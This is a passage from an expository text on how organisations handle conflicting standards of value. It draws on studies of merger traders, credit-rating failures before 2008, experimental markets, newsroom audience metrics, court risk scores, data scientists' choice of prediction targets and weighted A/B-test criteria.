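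A better reply is that the shop doesn't know what each level of spending will bring, although the table assumes it does. Long-run value depends on how customers will behave in five years, which nobody can learn from a table, so a manager told to maximise it can defend £6,000 or £10,000 as easily as before. In *David Stark, 2009, The sense of dissonance*, a review for evolutionary economists, Frenken (2011) adds that a firm operates in several institutional spheres at once, and that it is a mistake to think a single criterion decides its fate. He leaves open how economists should model a firm that faces several criteria.

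Jensen's point about accountability is harder to answer. In a heterarchy the manager's colleagues question her, and they often know more than the owner does. A colleague in sales who sees the weekly figures can ask why she spent £10,000 when £8,000 would have bought 96 points. But Stark's Hungarian managers escaped their questioners by changing standards, and Dumez notes that Stark cites the legal scholar Gunther Teubner on the danger of diluted responsibility. Accountability also requires someone who can impose consequences. The colleague in sales can demand a reason, but unless the firm gives him a say over her budget or appraisal, she can give a poor one and carry on.

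## Whether disagreement over value improves decisions: evidence since the 2008 financial crisis

Stark's field studies mostly follow people who were coping well with uncertainty, so they tend to show disagreement when it is helping. In *From dissonance to resonance*, Beunza and Stark (2012) returned to the merger desk of the Wall Street trading room to explain a loss. They asked how traders who distrusted their own models, and checked them against other people's every day, could all be wrong at the same time.

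### Reading rivals' beliefs from a price

Suppose a buyer has offered $50 a share for a company. The share trades at $46, and the traders expect it to fall to $35 if the merger fails. If the people whose trades set the price give the merger a probability *p* of going through, the price should be the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances:

46 = 50*p* + 35(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

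*p* = (price − price if the deal fails) ÷ (offer − price if the deal fails) = (46 − 35) ÷ (50 − 35) = 11 ÷ 15, or about 73 per cent

Traders call this way of finding the implied probability "backing out". Unlike the desk's shorter formula, it allows for the shares keeping some value if the merger fails, so the result depends on a guess about what they would then be worth. If that guess is $40 instead of $35, the same $46 share price implies a probability of only 60 per cent.

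If the desk's own research puts the chance at 90 per cent, the share is worth 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $35, or $48.50, and $46 is a bargain. But the gap between 90 and 73 per cent could mean that other traders know of an obstacle the desk has missed. Beunza and Stark compare the trader to someone who sees a clear sky but notices people carrying umbrellas. The sensible response is to check the forecast. They call using a model to compare one's own estimate with those of anonymous rivals "reflexive modelling".

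They watched the desk trade a merger on 27 March 2003. The evening before, Career Education, which ran vocational schools, had announced that it would buy a smaller competitor, Whitman Education. Max, the senior merger trader, and two colleagues spent the early morning listing ways the deal could fail. They established that regulators had approved it and that Whitman's weak summer sales reflected the school holidays. They also recalled Edison Schools, whose shares had collapsed amid accusations of corruption, and Max looked the company up in a database he had built of every merger the desk had traded. When the market opened, the spread, or gap between Whitman's price and the value of the offer, was a generous 10 per cent, and Max ordered 10,000 shares.

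By noon the spread had not narrowed. If the deal was as safe as the desk thought, rivals should have been buying too. "Are we missing something?" Max asked. A search of news databases found nothing new. Then a junior trader rang the broker who handled Whitman's shares on the exchange floor and learned that hardly anyone was hedging the stock. Max concluded that other merger traders had not noticed the deal, so the wide spread did not reflect their opinion of it. He had his junior discreetly buy another 10,000 shares. The merger went through on 1 July and earned the desk an annualised return of 17 per cent.

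The gap made the traders search harder, whereas people who follow a herd stop searching. The telephone call mattered just as much, because backing out works only if informed rivals have already traded on what they know and nothing unrelated to the merger has moved the price. Beunza and Stark say the practice raises returns, but they support this with accounts of individual trades, not a comparison of desks that used it with desks that did not. In the Whitman trade, the second look only confirmed what the traders had concluded from the first.

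### How agreement misled the merger traders

The same habit had cost the bank money in June 2001, when the European Commission was examining General Electric's agreed purchase of Honeywell, another large American company. The Commission had never before blocked a merger that American authorities had approved. Merger traders judged deals by comparing them with earlier ones, so their records did not cover this danger. The trading room's manager said that "everyone's database lacked a field".

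Late in February 2001 the business press published a burst of articles that mentioned Honeywell and Mario Monti, the European competition commissioner, but the spread hardly moved. The manager took the narrow spread as a sign that the desk had missed nothing and encouraged Max to raise his position from four million to six million. On 12 June the Commission declared its firm opposition to the merger, and Honeywell's shares fell by more than 10 per cent. Professional arbitrage traders lost more than $2.8 billion, their worst loss on a failed merger between 1984 and 2004, and International Securities lost $6 million.

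Beunza and Stark call the process "resonance" and break it into three steps:

1. Working separately, many desks gave too little weight to European objections.
2. Each desk checked the spread to see whether its rivals disagreed, and the spread was narrow because they had made the same mistake.
3. The desks took this as confirmation and increased their bets, which helped to keep the spread narrow for everyone else.

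To see why the check failed, suppose any one desk has a one in ten chance of overlooking a particular danger. If five desks rely on unrelated sources, the chance that all five overlook it is one in 100,000, so their agreement is very reassuring. If all five use the same kind of database, the chance is still one in ten and the agreement of the other four adds nothing, although the price on the screen looks the same in both cases.

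It was possible to disagree with other traders and profit from it. The hedge fund Atticus Global regularly bet against mergers when other traders were most confident they would go through, and it earned 10 per cent on this merger.

Beunza and Stark were not present when the merger collapsed, so they reconstructed the trade from press reports, prices and later interviews. They put their explanation to Max, who agreed with it, but people often accept a flattering account of a mistake, and this one portrays the traders as careful. The manager's figures also limit how much of the loss resonance can explain. If the loss grew in proportion to the position, the bank would have lost about $4 million without the false reassurance, so the missing field would account for most of the loss and resonance for about a third.

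### Two groups and one security

Beunza later wrote a book about the trading room, *Taking the Floor* (2019). Santana-Turégano, in *Book Review*, credits it with showing that resonance explains the 2008 crisis better than rival accounts, including the one that blames divisions inside the credit rating agencies. That claim is too strong, because resonance requires a market price from which rivals can infer one another's beliefs, and the securities that did the most damage in 2008 were rarely traded. The rating agency account fits those securities better.

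*The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) draws on trade documents and 87 interviews, 29 of them from before the crisis. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, studied two kinds of security. A mortgage-backed security gives investors claims on the repayments from a pool of home loans. The issuer divides these claims into layers called tranches. Investors in the bottom tranche bear the first losses, and those in the top tranche lose money only after everyone below them has lost their whole investment. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, originally divided claims on a pool of company debts in the same way.

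The two kinds of security looked alike, but specialists judged them differently. From the 1930s the American government had promoted long fixed-interest loans that borrowers could repay early without penalty, and state-backed bodies later guaranteed investors against default. Mortgage specialists therefore learned to worry about early repayment. CDO specialists, many of them trained in mathematics or physics, worried about correlation, the tendency of debts to default together. MacKenzie calls these habits "clusters of evaluation practices". He avoids "evaluation cultures" because it might suggest groups more uniform and closed than the ones he found.

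Correlation matters because a top tranche is safe only if the debts beneath it don't all fail at once. In an invented pool of ten securities, each has a 5 per cent chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if six or more default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 360,000. If the securities always default together, it is one in 20, even though each security's own chance of default is still 5 per cent.

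From around 1999 banks combined the two inventions by building CDOs out of tranches of mortgage-backed securities. The rating agencies kept their existing division of work. Their mortgage groups had already rated the tranches, and their CDO groups fed those ratings into the models they used for company debt. Standard & Poor's and Moody's, which rated nearly all CDOs, assumed a correlation of about 0.3 between securities backed by the same type of loan. One of MacKenzie's interviewees recalled that Standard & Poor's chose the number partly to stay consistent with earlier practice for companies.

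Each group followed its own procedure, and together they gave credit twice for the same diversification. The mortgage group gave credit for spreading loans across many regions. The CDO group then gave credit again for pooling the resulting securities, although their main remaining risk was a nationwide fall in house prices, which further pooling could not reduce.

Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency tested the assumption out of curiosity. They applied a simple model to the underlying mortgages and found a correlation of about 0.8. Another interviewee said a correlation of 0.5 would have been enough to make the riskier of these combined securities unprofitable to build. But the specialists never wrote up the result, because they were not responsible for rating these securities and thought their method crude.

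In its software, Standard & Poor's assumed that about 0.5 per cent of mortgage securities rated BBB, a middling grade, would default within three years. By July 2009, 56 per cent of the BBB-rated subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted. The International Monetary Fund estimated losses on the combined securities at $290 billion, the largest category in its $1.4 trillion total for the crisis.

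A trade at the bank Morgan Stanley suggests that such a division could do as much harm inside one company. Traders there had bet $2 billion that American mortgages would fail. To cover the cost of holding the bet, they insured $16 billion of top-rated tranches of the combined securities, which contained much the same mortgage debt they had bet against. They lost $9 billion. MacKenzie thinks that a correlation specialist elsewhere in the bank would have recognised the danger at once.

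The agencies had two methods of valuation, but the groups using them never had to defend their methods to each other. Having several standards creates no friction if nobody has to reconcile them. MacKenzie himself makes the contrast with Stark's work, suggesting that it may have taken a heterarchy to combine what the mortgage specialists knew about bad lending with what the CDO specialists knew about correlation. Several interviewees described the investment bank Goldman Sachs as more heterarchical than its competitors, and it sold or hedged its positions months before the crisis. MacKenzie calls his suggestion a conjecture and says that nobody can test it because banks will not give researchers the necessary access.

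An obvious alternative explanation is greed, since the agencies earned fees from the banks whose products they rated. MacKenzie counters with the case of "CDO-squareds", which banks built from tranches of company CDOs. The agencies earned fees on these too, but a single group rated both layers. That group assessed the underlying debts directly and counted their diversity only once, and the market for CDO-squareds never grew to anything like the same size.

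This is strong evidence that the division of work mattered, but it fits poorly with Stark's argument that disagreement improves decisions. The CDO-squared ratings were sounder because one group, with one method, was responsible for the whole product, and nobody had to disagree. An organisation might therefore avoid the agencies' mistake either by making its specialists argue or by putting one team in charge from beginning to end.

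### Experimental markets

A case study can't show what would have happened with different people involved. In *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* (2014), Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues, including Stark, assigned people to groups at random. They divided 180 people, recruited at one site in Southeast Asia and another in North America, into 30 markets of six traders. Sixteen markets consisted entirely of traders from the largest local ethnic group, and the other 14 included at least one trader from outside it.

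The traders saw one another in a waiting room, then went to separate cubicles, where they traded stocks anonymously by computer for ten rounds and kept what they earned. The researchers gave them everything they needed to calculate a stock's true value. Suppose a stock pays an average of 10 cents in each of ten rounds and nothing afterwards. It is worth $1 at the start and 50 cents when five rounds remain. Anyone who pays 90 cents at that point is either confused or hoping to resell it for more.

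Prices matched true values 58 per cent better in the diverse markets. Where 100 per cent is a perfect fit, the diverse markets scored about 30 points higher in Southeast Asia and 28 points higher in North America. Traders in the uniform markets accepted inflated offers more readily, and their bubbles burst more severely. Before trading began, participants had also priced stocks separately in ten imaginary situations. The two kinds of group did equally well on that task, and the gap appeared only once people could watch what others were paying.

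Levine and colleagues infer that people put too much trust in the decisions of others who resemble them, and that everyone in a mixed group scrutinises decisions more closely. The presence of minority traders was enough to change how all the traders behaved, whether or not the minority traders brought any special knowledge.

The finance professor Varma (2014), in *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, was persuaded by the theory but unimpressed by the experiment. No market consisted entirely of minority traders, so the design could not separate the effect of mixing from the effect of who the minority traders were. The researchers had recruited people with training in business or finance, and members of a minority who chose that training might have been unusually able. Equal scores on a written test before trading weaken this objection, though the test may miss some of the skills that trading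 requires. Varma also pointed out that the traders could not see or speak to one another while trading, which blocked a main way diversity might help. The effect appeared anyway, so this point makes the result more surprising but does not refute it.

Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate*, repeated well-known experiments of this type with 166 markets and 1,544 participants. Of 14 results originally reported as statistically significant, only three replicated, and the new effects averaged 2.9 per cent of the original size. One of the results that failed to replicate also concerned the mix of traders. Eckel and Füllbrunn (2015), in *Thar SHE Blows*, had reported smaller bubbles in markets with more women. That failure doesn't show that Levine and colleagues were wrong, but their 30 markets are a small sample in a field where so many results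 have failed to replicate.

The experiment also differs from the situation Stark's theory describes, because the traders all wanted to earn money and had the same correct way of valuing a stock. The researchers varied people's ethnic backgrounds, not their standards of value. If the result is sound, it supports the claim that too much trust spreads errors, which is also what went wrong with Honeywell. It doesn't show what happens when people disagree about what is worth having.

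### Video-game teams

*Game Changer* (de Vaan, Stark and Vedres, 2015), a study of video-game teams, addresses that question more directly. It measures team members' experience separately from their social ties, and a game's originality separately from critics' opinion of it.

For each developer, the researchers listed the stylistic elements of every game that person had worked on. The smaller the overlap between two developers' lists, the greater the "cognitive distance" between them. In a simplified example, one developer's past games included racing, sport and a driver's-eye view, and another's included horror, puzzles and a driver's-eye view. They share one element out of five, so their overlap is 20 per cent and their distance is 80 per cent.

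De Vaan and colleagues used the same careers to identify social ties. People who had made a game together counted as a group, and a new team might contain several groups. Two groups might be unconnected, linked by somebody outside them, or overlapping, with at least one person belonging to both. De Vaan and colleagues call this overlap "structural folding". Suppose four people who made a racing game join four who made a horror game, and one of the horror developers had also worked on the racing game. The two groups overlap through her. De Vaan and colleagues expected such overlaps to help most when the groups had very different experience, and the data supported this.

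The records cover some 12,500 games, so chance is unlikely to have produced the pattern, but nobody assigned developers to teams at random. A rich studio with a good reputation can hire people of varied experience, keep some of them together from one project to the next, and give them time to polish the game. Some of the effect that de Vaan and colleagues attribute to team structure may therefore come from the studio. The records also cover only released games, so they omit some of the worst results of friction, such as quarrels that led a publisher to cancel a project.

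### When every goal has a veto

Research on firms with several goals suggests the opposite. In 2009, the management scholars Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal simulated on computers how organisations search for improvements while pursuing many goals. When the goals were only weakly related, the search tended to freeze because the simulated decision-makers could seldom find a change that did well on all of them.

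The online shop illustrates the reason. Suppose each proposed change to its recommendation tool is equally likely to raise or lower any given metric, and that the metrics move independently. If the shop accepts only changes that lower none of its metrics, half the proposals pass when it has one metric, one in eight when it has three, and one in 64 when it has six. The metrics it added to protect things it cares about now block almost every change. Metrics that rise and fall together block fewer changes, but they also give people less to disagree about.

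Levinthal and Claus Rerup argued in 2021 that having several goals also makes it harder to learn from experience. If version X raises revenue and lowers satisfaction, the sales team can record a success and the service team a failure, and the shop may learn nothing.

In the simulations, organisations escaped the freeze by pursuing only some of their goals, giving different goals to different units, or attending to their goals in turn. MacKenzie's account of the rating agencies is a reason to be wary of dividing goals between units. The agencies gave different questions to different groups, which let both groups work quickly but left nobody to check whether their answers fitted together. Dividing goals helps with the search for improvements, but somebody still has to bring the units together before the organisation commits itself.

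Under the simulation's rules, decision-makers could not come up with a new option by arguing, as the service staff did in the invented quarrel over returned shoes. Stark claims that friction adds options, while Ethiraj and Levinthal show how hard it is to choose from a given list when any one goal can rule an option out. Both can be true of the same firm, and which effect is larger depends on how often arguments produce new options, which nobody has measured.

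### A charity's compromise

In a study published in 2013, the accounting researchers Robert Chenhall, Matthew Hall and David Smith followed Voluntary Service Overseas, a charity that sends volunteers to work in poorer countries, as it developed a way of judging its own programmes. Staff had to build their disagreement into the measures. Some wanted consistent indicators so that managers could compare countries. Others thought uniform scores would miss what was particular to each programme and what the people running it had learned.

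The charity adopted a system that combined common indicators with room for written accounts, which neither camp would have designed alone. Chenhall, Hall and Smith argue that this imperfection could help, because people who see that a measure is incomplete have a reason to keep discussing it. Drawing on Stark, they suggest that friction over the design of a performance measure can be useful.

Unlike the imaginary hospital's reserved appointments, this compromise could hold even if people asked which principle it served. The charity's staff knew what each side wanted, and the form they filled in showed both demands.

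The study explains how people who value different things can come to accept one set of measures. It doesn't establish that the charity's volunteers did more good as a result, which would be much harder to show.

### When disagreement helped

Disagreement was useful to the merger traders only when their rivals had reached their views by another route. Before relying on a consensus, an organisation can check whether the people who agree used different evidence. If the online shop's sales and service teams both predict that version Y will please customers because of the same two-week trial, the shop has only one piece of evidence.

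Someone responsible for the result also has to hear the disagreement. The CDO specialists who found a correlation of 0.8 had the dissenting estimate their agency needed, but nobody responsible for acting on it received it. By contrast, the person at the merger desk who noticed the gap could change the trade.

How people respond to the gap also matters. Max took it as a reason to ask what others might know. If he had averaged his estimate of 90 per cent with the implied probability of 73, he would have got about 82, bought a few shares fewer and learned nothing. Averaging is reasonable when several honest estimates differ by chance, but it hides the case in which one person has noticed something that the rest have missed.

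The research on game teams adds a social condition, that some people belong to both groups and can presumably explain each to the other. MacKenzie found no such overlap between the mortgage and CDO groups, and one interviewee described communication between them as "very poor".

The evidence that disagreement corrects errors comes mainly from settings such as the merger trades and the experimental markets, where an event or a calculation eventually showed who had been right. The game study relies on critics' judgement instead, and at the charity no later result could show how much comparable scores were worth relative to local description. Disagreement there could at most give people a better set of measures and the freedom to reopen the question. Stark counts that freedom as a benefit, though a manager with a deadline may not.

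## Audience figures and risk scores at work in the 2010s

The staff of Voluntary Service Overseas argued about how to measure their work while they were still designing the measures. Many professionals in the 2010s had no such chance, because other people had chosen the measures for them. Journalists began to see, minute by minute, how many people were reading each article, and American judges began to find a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk in the case file. Both occupations already had their own standards of good work.

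The sociologist Angèle Christin studied both audience figures and risk scores. For *Metrics at Work* (2020), she did four years of fieldwork in American and French web newsrooms and interviewed more than a hundred journalists. She concentrated on two news sites, which she calls The Notebook (New York) and LaPlace (Paris). Bastin (2021), in *Le public et ses algorithmes*, identifies them as Slate and Rue89. Former journalists from the newspaper *Libération* had founded Rue89 on Slate's model. Both sites needed a large audience, hired young journalists who wrote more and demanded less, and had specialists choose headlines and search terms to attract visitors. Both also used Chartbeat, software that shows how many people are currently reading each article.

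### One dashboard in New York and Paris

In New York, the editors used Chartbeat to run the site. They moved the culture section away from subjects like opera and towards reviews of television series, which drew more clicks. When a decision affected the site's finances, they cited traffic to end the argument. Bastin compares this to what the historian Theodore Porter called "trust in numbers", because an impersonal figure makes a decision look neutral and hard to contest. The staff writers cared much less about traffic. They judged an article by what other journalists thought of it, and some ignored the emails about how their own pieces had done.

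In Paris, by contrast, the editors preferred their own impression of the audience to the figures, and according to the Sydney Review of Books they felt a duty to publish important articles whatever the traffic. The writers called Chartbeat "hell" but kept looking at it. They joked cynically about how well stories about sex and former president Nicolas Sarkozy did on the front page, but The Society Pages reports that some told Christin the figures affected their mood or their choice of stories.

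Christin had reason to expect the opposite, because the French state subsidises the press and commercial pressure is therefore weaker there, as she explained in Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018). She argues that clicks meant different things in the two newsrooms. To the New York writers they meant advertising money, so the writers could treat traffic as a technical game unrelated to their worth as journalists. To the Paris writers they were also a sign that citizens were listening, which mattered because French journalists have long seen themselves as taking part in public debate. A Paris writer who dismissed clicks as mere commerce would also have been dismissing evidence that she had a public. In Boltanski and Thévenot's terms, traffic measured market worth in New York and a mixture of market, fame and civic worth in Paris.

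The division of work mattered too. At The Notebook, editors were responsible for the site's commercial success and writers for the writing. At LaPlace, roles overlapped, and each journalist had to work out what counted as good performance. An LSE review of the book (2021) calls the first arrangement bureaucratic power and the second disciplinary power, in which people constantly monitor themselves.

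In *Web analytics in the workplace*, Christin (2015) suggests that clicks spread through newsrooms because their meaning was vague, so that "everybody can project his or her own interests on them". The web designers at NetKnowHow had shared the similarly vague word "user", but they argued about what it meant. People in the newsrooms could hold different views of a click for years without having to defend them to each other.

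According to the LSE review, journalists on insecure contracts or in sections with a less "serious" reputation relied on metrics to prove that their work had value. Christin also found several sites in both cities that paid writers by the click, as a share of the advertising revenue their articles brought in. The New York writers who left their traffic emails unread could do so because they were secure staff at a respected publication.

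Bastin doubts that two sites can represent two countries. *Libération* had always been at the edge of French journalism, and Rue89 never established itself as Slate did. He thinks Christin's results might have been very different if she had chosen Mediapart, a French site founded in the same year on a very different basis. A comparison within the United States supports his doubt. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Traffic Factories*, Gawker Media and *The New York Times* both bought Chartbeat, but traffic figures were highly visible and influential at Gawker and neither at the *Times*. The evidence that organisations use the same software differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that nationality explains the difference.

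### Risk scores in courts and police departments

A risk score in a criminal court estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or to miss a hearing. Software usually computes it from a few facts, such as age and criminal record. Supporters argue that these tools are more objective and efficient than human judgement, but critics dispute whether the calculation can be fair to both Black and white defendants. The score also conflicts with a professional standard, because it describes a group of similar people, whereas lawyers and judges see their job as deciding what to do with one person.

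In a 2017 article, Christin compared courts with newsrooms. Her main finding, as Stanford News (2017) reported it, was a gap in both places between how algorithms were meant to be used and how people actually used them. Legal professionals and journalists both protected their work from the numbers by dragging their feet, gaming the tools or criticising them openly.

She then compared a midsized criminal court with a large urban police department in *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2020), written with the sociologist Sarah Brayne. Brayne and Christin heard similar arguments for the software in both places, and saw staff resist it in similar ways, by using it as little as possible and obscuring the data that went into it. They concluded that predictive tools moved discretion, the freedom to judge a case on its merits, to less visible parts of the organisation, where it was harder to hold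 people to account.

In an invented example, a court's questionnaire gives defendants points for youth, past arrests, unemployment and having no fixed address, and seven points or more means "high risk". A young man has five points from his age, record and lack of work, and he has slept on his sister's sofa for two months. The judge reads "medium" if the officer filling in the form counts the sofa as a fixed address, and "high" if she doesn't, because having no fixed address adds two points.

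The officer could honestly give either answer. A judge who disagrees with a score in open court can expect the lawyers to ask why, but in the invented court the officer makes her choice at a desk and passes on a total, so her opinion about a sofa reaches the judge as a measurement. Brayne said in the University of Texas at Austin's *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing* that "the appearance of objectivity is where the danger lies".

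### How staff handled a number they did not accept

Ignoring a metric, using it selectively, gaming it and moving discretion out of sight have different effects on the organisation.

| Response | Example | What a superior sees | Effect on the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring it | New York writers leave traffic emails unread | Very little, unless she asks | None |
| Using it selectively | *Times* editors cite traffic mainly when it supports a choice they have already made | A decision backed by data | None, but people hear only part of it |
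| Gaming it | Specialists reword a headline to attract clicks | A better figure | It rises even if the article is no better |
| Moving discretion | A court officer decides what counts as an address | A score that seems free of judgement | It contains a hidden judgement |

Having more metrics makes it easier to use them selectively. Suppose an editor wants to keep a story on the front page and can look up five figures, including clicks, reading time and shares. If each is as likely to favour the story as not, and the five are unrelated, at least one will favour it 31 times out of 32. An organisation that adds metrics to represent every standard therefore also makes it easier for a skilled advocate to argue selectively, unless colleagues can ask about the other figures.

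Gaming and hidden discretion do more lasting damage to the data than a judge's decision to ignore the score, which leaves the records unchanged. If court officers answer generously for defendants they pity, the people who later update the tool will learn from the altered answers. They may conclude that a fixed address predicts very little, because so many people without one are recorded as having one.

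These responses preserved other standards, as a heterarchy does. The New York writers went on judging articles by the opinion of their peers while their editors judged them by traffic. But units in a heterarchy also have to give each other reasons, and writers who left emails unread gave none. The Notebook looks more like a hierarchy with a sheltered profession inside it. At LaPlace the authority was looser, but each writer weighed the competing standards largely in private, which caused a good deal of anxiety.

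The court and the police department were even further from Stark's idea. People there quietly worked around a tool they had not asked for. Open criticism is the only response that resembles friction, because the people who chose the metric can hear it and reply.

Christin proposed that news sites could keep both standards by running a "double newsroom", in which one part seeks traffic and funds investigative reporting in the other. She pointed to BuzzFeed as a site that had recently tried something similar. This arrangement would protect the reporters, but it would be a heterarchy only if each part could question the other, for example about how much of the money should go to investigations.

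### How "a good lead" became a credit score

Somebody has to decide what a score should predict before court staff can work around it. Samir Passi, an information scientist at Cornell University, watched people make this kind of decision while he worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017. The staff knew he was also studying them. He and his co-authors drew on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

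Some conflicts between metrics were easy to see. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes a project to predict which customers of a subsidiary would cancel its services. A business analyst at the subsidiary had expected 80 or 90 per cent accuracy. Of the customers the better model marked as likely to leave, only about 30 in every 100 did. The data scientists stopped emphasising that figure and instead gave the subsidiary a list of customers ranked by risk.

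The subsidiary's technology chief cared most about reaching every customer who was about to leave. His staff contacted 2,700 customers a month, and he would be satisfied for the time being if these included all 500 who were about to leave, even though the other 2,200 contacts would be unnecessary. Later he would try to cut the list to 1,000. The data scientists treated unnecessary calls as the worse error and tuned their models to avoid marking contented customers by mistake.

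Passi and Jackson compare such teams to Stark's heterarchies, because people responded to uncertainty by justifying the worth of their data and models to one another. The comparison is supported by a second project, in which business staff from another unit refused even a pilot test because a data scientist could not explain why his model made particular decisions. The staff could withhold approval as well as ask for reasons.

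The same project involved a conflict of values that nobody noticed. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, follow it through the choice of a target variable, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. Another subsidiary collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The aim then changed in stages:

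1. **From quality to finance.** Some staff thought a good lead was someone with a suitable salary, others someone who wanted a car the dealer had in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and settled on the chance that the dealer could arrange a loan.
2. **From finance to a dealer's decision.** Dealers had different rules, so the model would match each person with the dealer most likely to say yes. But few dealers told the company whom they had approved, and the data scientists said they had too little data.
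3. **From the decision to a credit score.** The company had approximate credit scores for about a tenth of its leads. If a model could predict the scores of the rest, the staff could use them as a substitute for the dealers' decisions.
4. **From a score to a cut-off.** The scores came in ranges that overlapped, such as 476–525 from one supplier and 451–500 from another. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts offered a shortcut. Market research and trade wisdom suggested that people above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the model needed only to sort people into those above 500 and those below.

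The shortcut solved a problem of untidy data, but it also changed who might get a loan. Suppose Ana has a score of 480 and lives near a dealer who has often lent to people like her. The matching model would send the dealer her details, but the cut-off would exclude her. Ben has a score of 520 but lives in an area whose residents dealers have usually turned down. The matching model, trained on those refusals, might never send his details to anyone, but under the cut-off they would go to a dealer.

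Passi and Barocas don't think either version is obviously fairer. The matching model follows the dealers' past decisions, including any prejudice in them, and the cut-off excludes people whom some dealers would have accepted. The staff never debated this choice. The analysts supplied the number 500, the data scientists ruled out the alternative for lack of data, and whether to buy better data depended on its cost and likely usefulness. Each decision was sensible for the person who made it, but nobody represented the borrowers in the meetings that Passi and Barocas describe.

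The model also performed poorly. Passi and Jackson report that the data scientist got a respectable result only after deleting everyone who scored 476–525, the range around the cut-off of 500. Of the people his model then placed above 500, 76 per cent belonged there, but he had left out the people for whom the cut-off mattered most. The case shows how a choice of values can pass as a technical fix, but not that any borrower was harmed, since the company eventually halted the project.

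The company's own teams formed something like a heterarchy, because analysts and data scientists had to persuade each other and either group could stop a project. The people whom the model sorted had no such say, and neither did the workers left out of the Hungarian partnerships.

### Data scientists interviewed in 2023

More recent research confirms much of this and corrects part of it. In autumn 2023, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare for *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025). The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks and described their own projects, so the study is weaker evidence than Passi's observations of what people do when nobody asks them to explain it, but it covers more organisations.

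The interviewees also changed their targets to suit the data. One researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the measurements already in the data. Another interviewee had a model that combined several signs of student "engagement", but engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their belief that a new feature had worked. The data scientist went back to a single outcome that these colleagues regarded as "hard data". Data scientists could thus choose a target because colleagues found it easier to accept, even if it measured less.

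Passi and Barocas had found that practical matters such as cost and available data shaped targets far more than people's moral commitments did. Guerdan and colleagues found that data scientists do ask whether a target measures what it should, though usually without the technical vocabulary. They were more flexible about this than about how well the model predicted. One would not continue with a project unless the model scored at least 0.7 on a standard scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. None of them had a comparable minimum for how well the target measured what it should. They allowed more slack when they thought little depended on the result.

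One target shows how much judgement can go into a formula. An interviewee wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new university students. A model predicted each student's school grades from standardised test scores, and the interviewee treated the difference as work ethic:

work ethic = actual grade average − grade average predicted from test scores

A student whose test scores predict an average of 3.4 but who earns 2.9 gets −0.5, which counts as a poor work ethic. The interviewee had some evidence for the measure, since it helped predict who later stayed on and graduated. But a student who worked night shifts to support a family could get the same −0.5 and would also be more likely to drop out. The measure's success at prediction therefore doesn't show whether a low score reflects a lack of effort or difficult circumstances, and calling it "work ethic" treats both as the student's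 fault.

In another project, the people being scored did influence the metric. A company that marked school essays by computer, on a scale of one to six, had adopted the most common measure of how well a model agrees with human markers. The model that did best on this measure almost never gave a six, and some students rewrote an essay 30 or more times trying to get one. The company then switched to a measure that gave up some accuracy so that students had a real chance of a six. The students took no part in the company's discussions, but unlike the applicants for car loans, they could keep resubmitting their work until someone noticed.

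## Calculating with metrics that conflict, 2012 to the present

Like the company that marked essays, large web companies often have to accept a worse result on one metric to improve another. They run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) write that a platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year.

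The results of an A/B test often conflict. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) gives the example of a change that may lead to fewer but longer visits, with more views but fewer engagements. Managers can't hold a meeting about each of 10,000 tests, so companies write rules for deciding when metrics conflict.

### Weighted scores

One such rule adds the metrics up. Experimenters call the measure that decides a test the "overall evaluation criterion". *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) defines it as a quantitative measure of the experiment's objective, possibly a weighted combination of several objectives. *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) advises companies to combine their measures of success into one that they believe affects their long-term goals. Kohavi's reason,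 quoted in Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Overall Evaluation Criterion" mean?*, is that a single metric "forces trade-offs to be made once for multiple experiments". This helps because if a company fixes its weights in advance, no team can choose them after seeing which version each weighting favours.

In the imaginary online shop, suppose the analysts express changes in sales and satisfaction in comparable units, for example by dividing each change by how much the metric normally varies between customers. Version X scores +3 on sales and −1 on satisfaction. Version Y scores +0.5 and +1. If *w* is the weight on sales and 1 − *w* the weight on satisfaction, the totals are:

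- X: 3*w* − (1 − *w*) = 4*w* − 1
- Y: 0.5*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 − 0.5*w*

X scores higher than Y if 4*w* − 1 is greater than 1 − 0.5*w*, which means *w* must exceed 4/9, or about 0.44. The shop therefore releases X with a weight of 0.5 and Y with a weight of 0.4. A trial on ten times as many visitors would estimate the four figures more precisely, but it would provide no information about *w*.

Equal weights do not avoid the choice, because their effect depends on the units. If the analysts had used a scale on which every change in satisfaction was twice as large, X would score +3 and −2, and Y +0.5 and +2. Equal weights would then favour Y by 1.25 to 0.5, even though the customers had behaved in the same way.

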